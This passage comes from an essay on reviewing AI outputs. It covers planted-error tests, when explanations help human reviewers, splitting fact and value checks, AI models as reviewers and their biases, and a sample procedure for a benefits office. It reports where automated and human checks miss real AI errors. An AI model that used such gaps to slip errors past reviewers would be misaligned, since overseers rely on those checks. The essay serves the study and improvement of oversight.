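Planted errors must also be realistic. Airport security staff see fictional weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that they recognise some as artificial. Tests of automated checks have the same problem. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), the checks that relied on an AI judge led the system to withhold 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong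 answers the tested model had really produced. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of a sample of correct answers, so it may have done little better than chance on real errors.

A few planted errors are not enough to measure an individual reviewer's skill reliably. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that testing a reviewer on 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would estimate $d'$ (how well the reviewer tells the two apart) with a standard error of about 0.25. A reviewer who scored 1.5 could plausibly have a true $d'$ anywhere from about 1 to 2. At one planted error per working day, the test would take about five months.

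### When do explanations help?

Explanations meant to help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones often just make them more accepting. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, although inconsistencies in the explanations reduced this over-reliance. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

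An experiment on law school admission questions is more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw an explanation by a language model. The explanation raised participants' agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, their correction of its wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%, and their overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so participants with explanations were more accurate than the AI, though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

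The effect of an explanation may depend on whether it makes the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If a benefits office's AI gives a fraud rate and links to the table it came from, a reviewer can check the figure in a minute. A paragraph about fairness to taxpayers may be more persuasive, but it doesn't make the figure easier to check.

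### Should different people check facts and values?

When one reviewer checks everything, an argument about fairness may distract them from a false figure, as in the benefits office example. Having different people check the facts and the values could improve discrimination on both. It would also let each reviewer use a suitable threshold, since a wrong date and an unjust refusal do different amounts of harm.

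There is very little evidence on dividing up a task in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. Their average effect was positive (0.22 standard deviations), but the 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. These experiments also divided work between a person and a machine rather than between two people.

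Two reviewers will also raise more false alarms than one. Suppose each wrongly objects to 23% of sound material, as the reviewer with the best threshold did in the worked example. If their mistakes are independent, about 40% of entirely sound outputs will get at least one objection. Reviewers should therefore be able to send back a single claim without rejecting the whole output.

The order matters too, because the person judging fairness needs the corrected figures first.

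### Can AI systems do the reviewing?

AI reviewers don't get bored, and they can be much better than people at catching obvious faults. For example, Anthropic's automated check was much better than people at catching dangerous commands.

Different models also seem to miss different errors, which is a good reason to use several. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy to separate the models, so the researchers made harder ones, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reviewer should notice. The models caught surprisingly different errors.

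But that study didn't measure false alarms, which also add up. If three models each independently flag 10% of sound outputs, 27% of them will get at least one flag. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of every paper so that researchers can count false alarms.

A good AI reviewer may also weaken staff's own ability to catch errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with an excellent automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. Gan and Gan also cite some real-world evidence from a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors' detection rate for a type of growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI for other procedures. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the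 fall.

AI reviewers can have biases about humans and machines too. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight language models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The human was the more accurate one half the time, so a model without bias would have bet on each equally often. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the predictions were about students' performance or reoffending. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly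 better at picking the more accurate predictor when it was the algorithm.

This looks like the gap between what people say about machines and what they do. But the models gave their ratings without any performance data, so the two tests may not measure the same attitude. The pattern also didn't hold when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 on six newer models. The average difference in trust was close to zero, and the models more often rated the algorithm higher than the human. They were also much better at picking the stronger predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). An organisation would therefore have to test the particular model it uses. None of the bets involved a moral judgement, so the results are little evidence of how an AI would review one.

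### A procedure for one mixed output

The benefits office could review its AI's recommendation to refuse the housing claim like this:

1. A clerk lists the AI's factual claims separately from its recommendation.
2. A fact-checker compares each claim with the office's records, without seeing the recommendation. Several AI models can flag suspicious claims, but the checker opens the source. The checker corrects the fraud rate from 30% to 3%.
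3. The AI makes a new recommendation from the corrected facts.
4. A caseworker reads the file and the corrected facts, and records a decision before seeing what the AI recommends.
5. If the caseworker and the AI agree, the decision takes effect. If they disagree, a senior caseworker decides from the same file without seeing either answer.
6. A supervisor regularly adds test cases, some faulty and some sound, and tells reviewers promptly how they did. Staff review some cases without AI flags to keep in practice.

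Neither caseworker sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, so its label can't influence them. At least one person has also reached each decision independently, which partly meets the demand for human accountability. If there are three options (pay, delay or refuse), all three answers could differ, and the office would need a rule for that. Because the full procedure takes several people, the office might use it only for refusals, delays and a random sample of approvals.

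| Step | Fault it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts from values (1–2) | Discrimination, and a threshold for each | Three loosely related experiments, inconclusive |
| AI flags (2) | Discrimination | Good at planted errors, weaker on real ones |
| New recommendation from corrected facts (3) | Errors carried over from false facts | None |
| Independent judgements and a tie-breaker (4–5) | Poor use of advice | Reanalysis of ten datasets, all with known answers |
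| Test cases with feedback (6) | Discrimination and threshold | Experiments on visual search |
| Practice without AI flags (6) | Loss of skill | A simulation and observational studies |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and there is no direct evidence that any step works for moral content. Steps 4 and 5 are the most uncertain. Two independent answers that match are more likely to be right on a factual question, but on a question of fairness the caseworker and the AI may agree because they share a prejudice. The claim would then never reach the senior caseworker.
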